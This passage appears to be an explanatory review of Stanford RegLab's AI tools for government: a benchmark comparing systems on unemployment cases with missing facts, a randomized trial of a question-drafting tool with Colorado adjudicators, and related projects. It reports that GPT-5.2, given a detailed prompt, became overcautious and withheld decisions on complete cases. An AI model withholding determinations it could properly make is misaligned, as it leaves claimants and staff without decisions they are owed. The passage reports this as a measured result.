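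In one of the paper's examples, an employer permanently cut a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, citing its budget, and the worker quit within a week. Similar local jobs paid $32 to $38. Under Colorado's guidance, the cut must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected and not accepted the new terms. The new wage was $7 below the bottom of the local range, which suggests the cut was unreasonable. But adjudicators are also supposed to consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay and whether coworkers accepted it. The example does not include those facts or state that the worker objected. SPEC treats unstated facts as unknown, so on a strict reading both requirements go in G and the answer is "inconclusive", with a list of questions to ask. The reviewing agent may make reasonable inferences, though, so it might count quitting within a week as an objection.

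Four standard systems, given the same Colorado materials through RAG, averaged 15% on the cases with missing facts. The table compares SPEC with two of these systems, each tested with a standard prompt and then a longer one with instructions on when to withhold a decision.

| System | All cases | Complete cases | Cases with missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 42% | 84% | 8% |
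| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed prompt | 64% | 90% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, standard prompt | 54% | 85% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt | 80% | 68% | 90% |
| SPEC, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The 15% figure overstates the problem, because the standard prompt told the systems to "provide clear determination" and did not mention that a case might be inconclusive. The detailed prompt allows a fairer comparison, and SPEC still did better overall, mainly because GPT-5.2 became too cautious and withheld decisions on complete cases. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may need less help.

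Afane and colleagues also acknowledge that real files are messier than cases with a fact removed, because accounts conflict and people disagree about which facts matter. They did not test SPEC with adjudicators, so its 89% benchmark score is weak evidence that staff would make better decisions with it.

### The Colorado trial

RegLab's trial with Colorado's adjudicators tested a different tool, which suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for workers and employers. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the lab built it with the US Department of Labor and the Colorado agency. Claims data had to stay on systems the agency controlled, so the team trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, instead of using a more powerful commercial one.

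Eight adjudicators worked through a sample of 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. The researchers randomly assigned each adjudicator to start with or without the tool and then switched them every week. Four adjudicators received each claim, two with the tool and two without. The eight adjudicators produced 788 sets of questions. Six reviewers from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

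All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes. But it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, a difference chance could easily explain. Editing the AI's drafts took up much of the time adjudicators gained by using the tool. They asked slightly more questions with it, an average of 4.3 compared with 3.8 without it. The reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with the tool and those written without it.

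Reviewers preferred both the model's unedited drafts and the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the questions the agency had originally sent. They favored the model's drafts over the originals in 54% of comparisons and the originals in 31%. For the unaided adjudicators' questions, the split was 56% to 26%. Without the unaided group, an agency might well have bought the tool based on the first result. The unaided adjudicators may have been better than average, had more time or taken more care because researchers were watching. Magesh and colleagues write that the model "significantly outperformed" the originals, which is too strong for a result based on 90 comparisons with a p-value of 0.1.

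They also suggest that the tool could help weaker adjudicators catch up. Reviewers strongly preferred the AI-assisted drafts of adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics. But only two adjudicators said this, and the team grouped people by survey answers instead of by experience. The idea is worth testing with newly hired staff.

The trial measured the questions but did not test whether the tool led to more correct decisions, shorter waits or fewer appeals. Any of these could change even if drafting time did not. The adjudicators also worked on old claims without the pressure of a backlog, and the tool might be most useful under that pressure.

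In June 2026, the project won an award for promising AI pilots from the Center for Civic Futures, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI in government. Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* praises the randomized trial but leaves out its main result. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, published by Arnold Ventures, one of the project's funders, refers to "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions", although the trial found no such effect. RegLab deserves credit for publishing a disappointing result about its own tool, but an official in another state who read only the publicity would get the wrong impression.

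### Deeds, pollution and a state assistant

The tool that searches Santa Clara County deeds for racial covenants has a clearer practical use, because it helps the county meet a legal duty. It received an honorable mention at the same awards. Its main benefits are probably that it saves staff time reading old deeds and improves the historical record of housing discrimination. Removing the covenants does not change who can buy a home, since the Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948.

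RegLab's environmental research covers pollution that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) helps regulate. In September 2026, RegLab announced the first study to link living near large livestock operations in California to the risk of preterm birth. The finding could help regulators decide which sites to inspect first, but the study did not test an AI tool. RegLab did not mention any EPA action in the announcement.

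In an evaluation also announced that month, RegLab is working with California's Office of Data and Innovation to design and carry out tests of how effective and reliable the AskCA assistant is while people are using it. The lab could measure accuracy by checking the assistant's answers against official rules. To measure the benefit to Californians, it would also need to test whether people who used AskCA were more likely to get the service they needed than similar people who did not.
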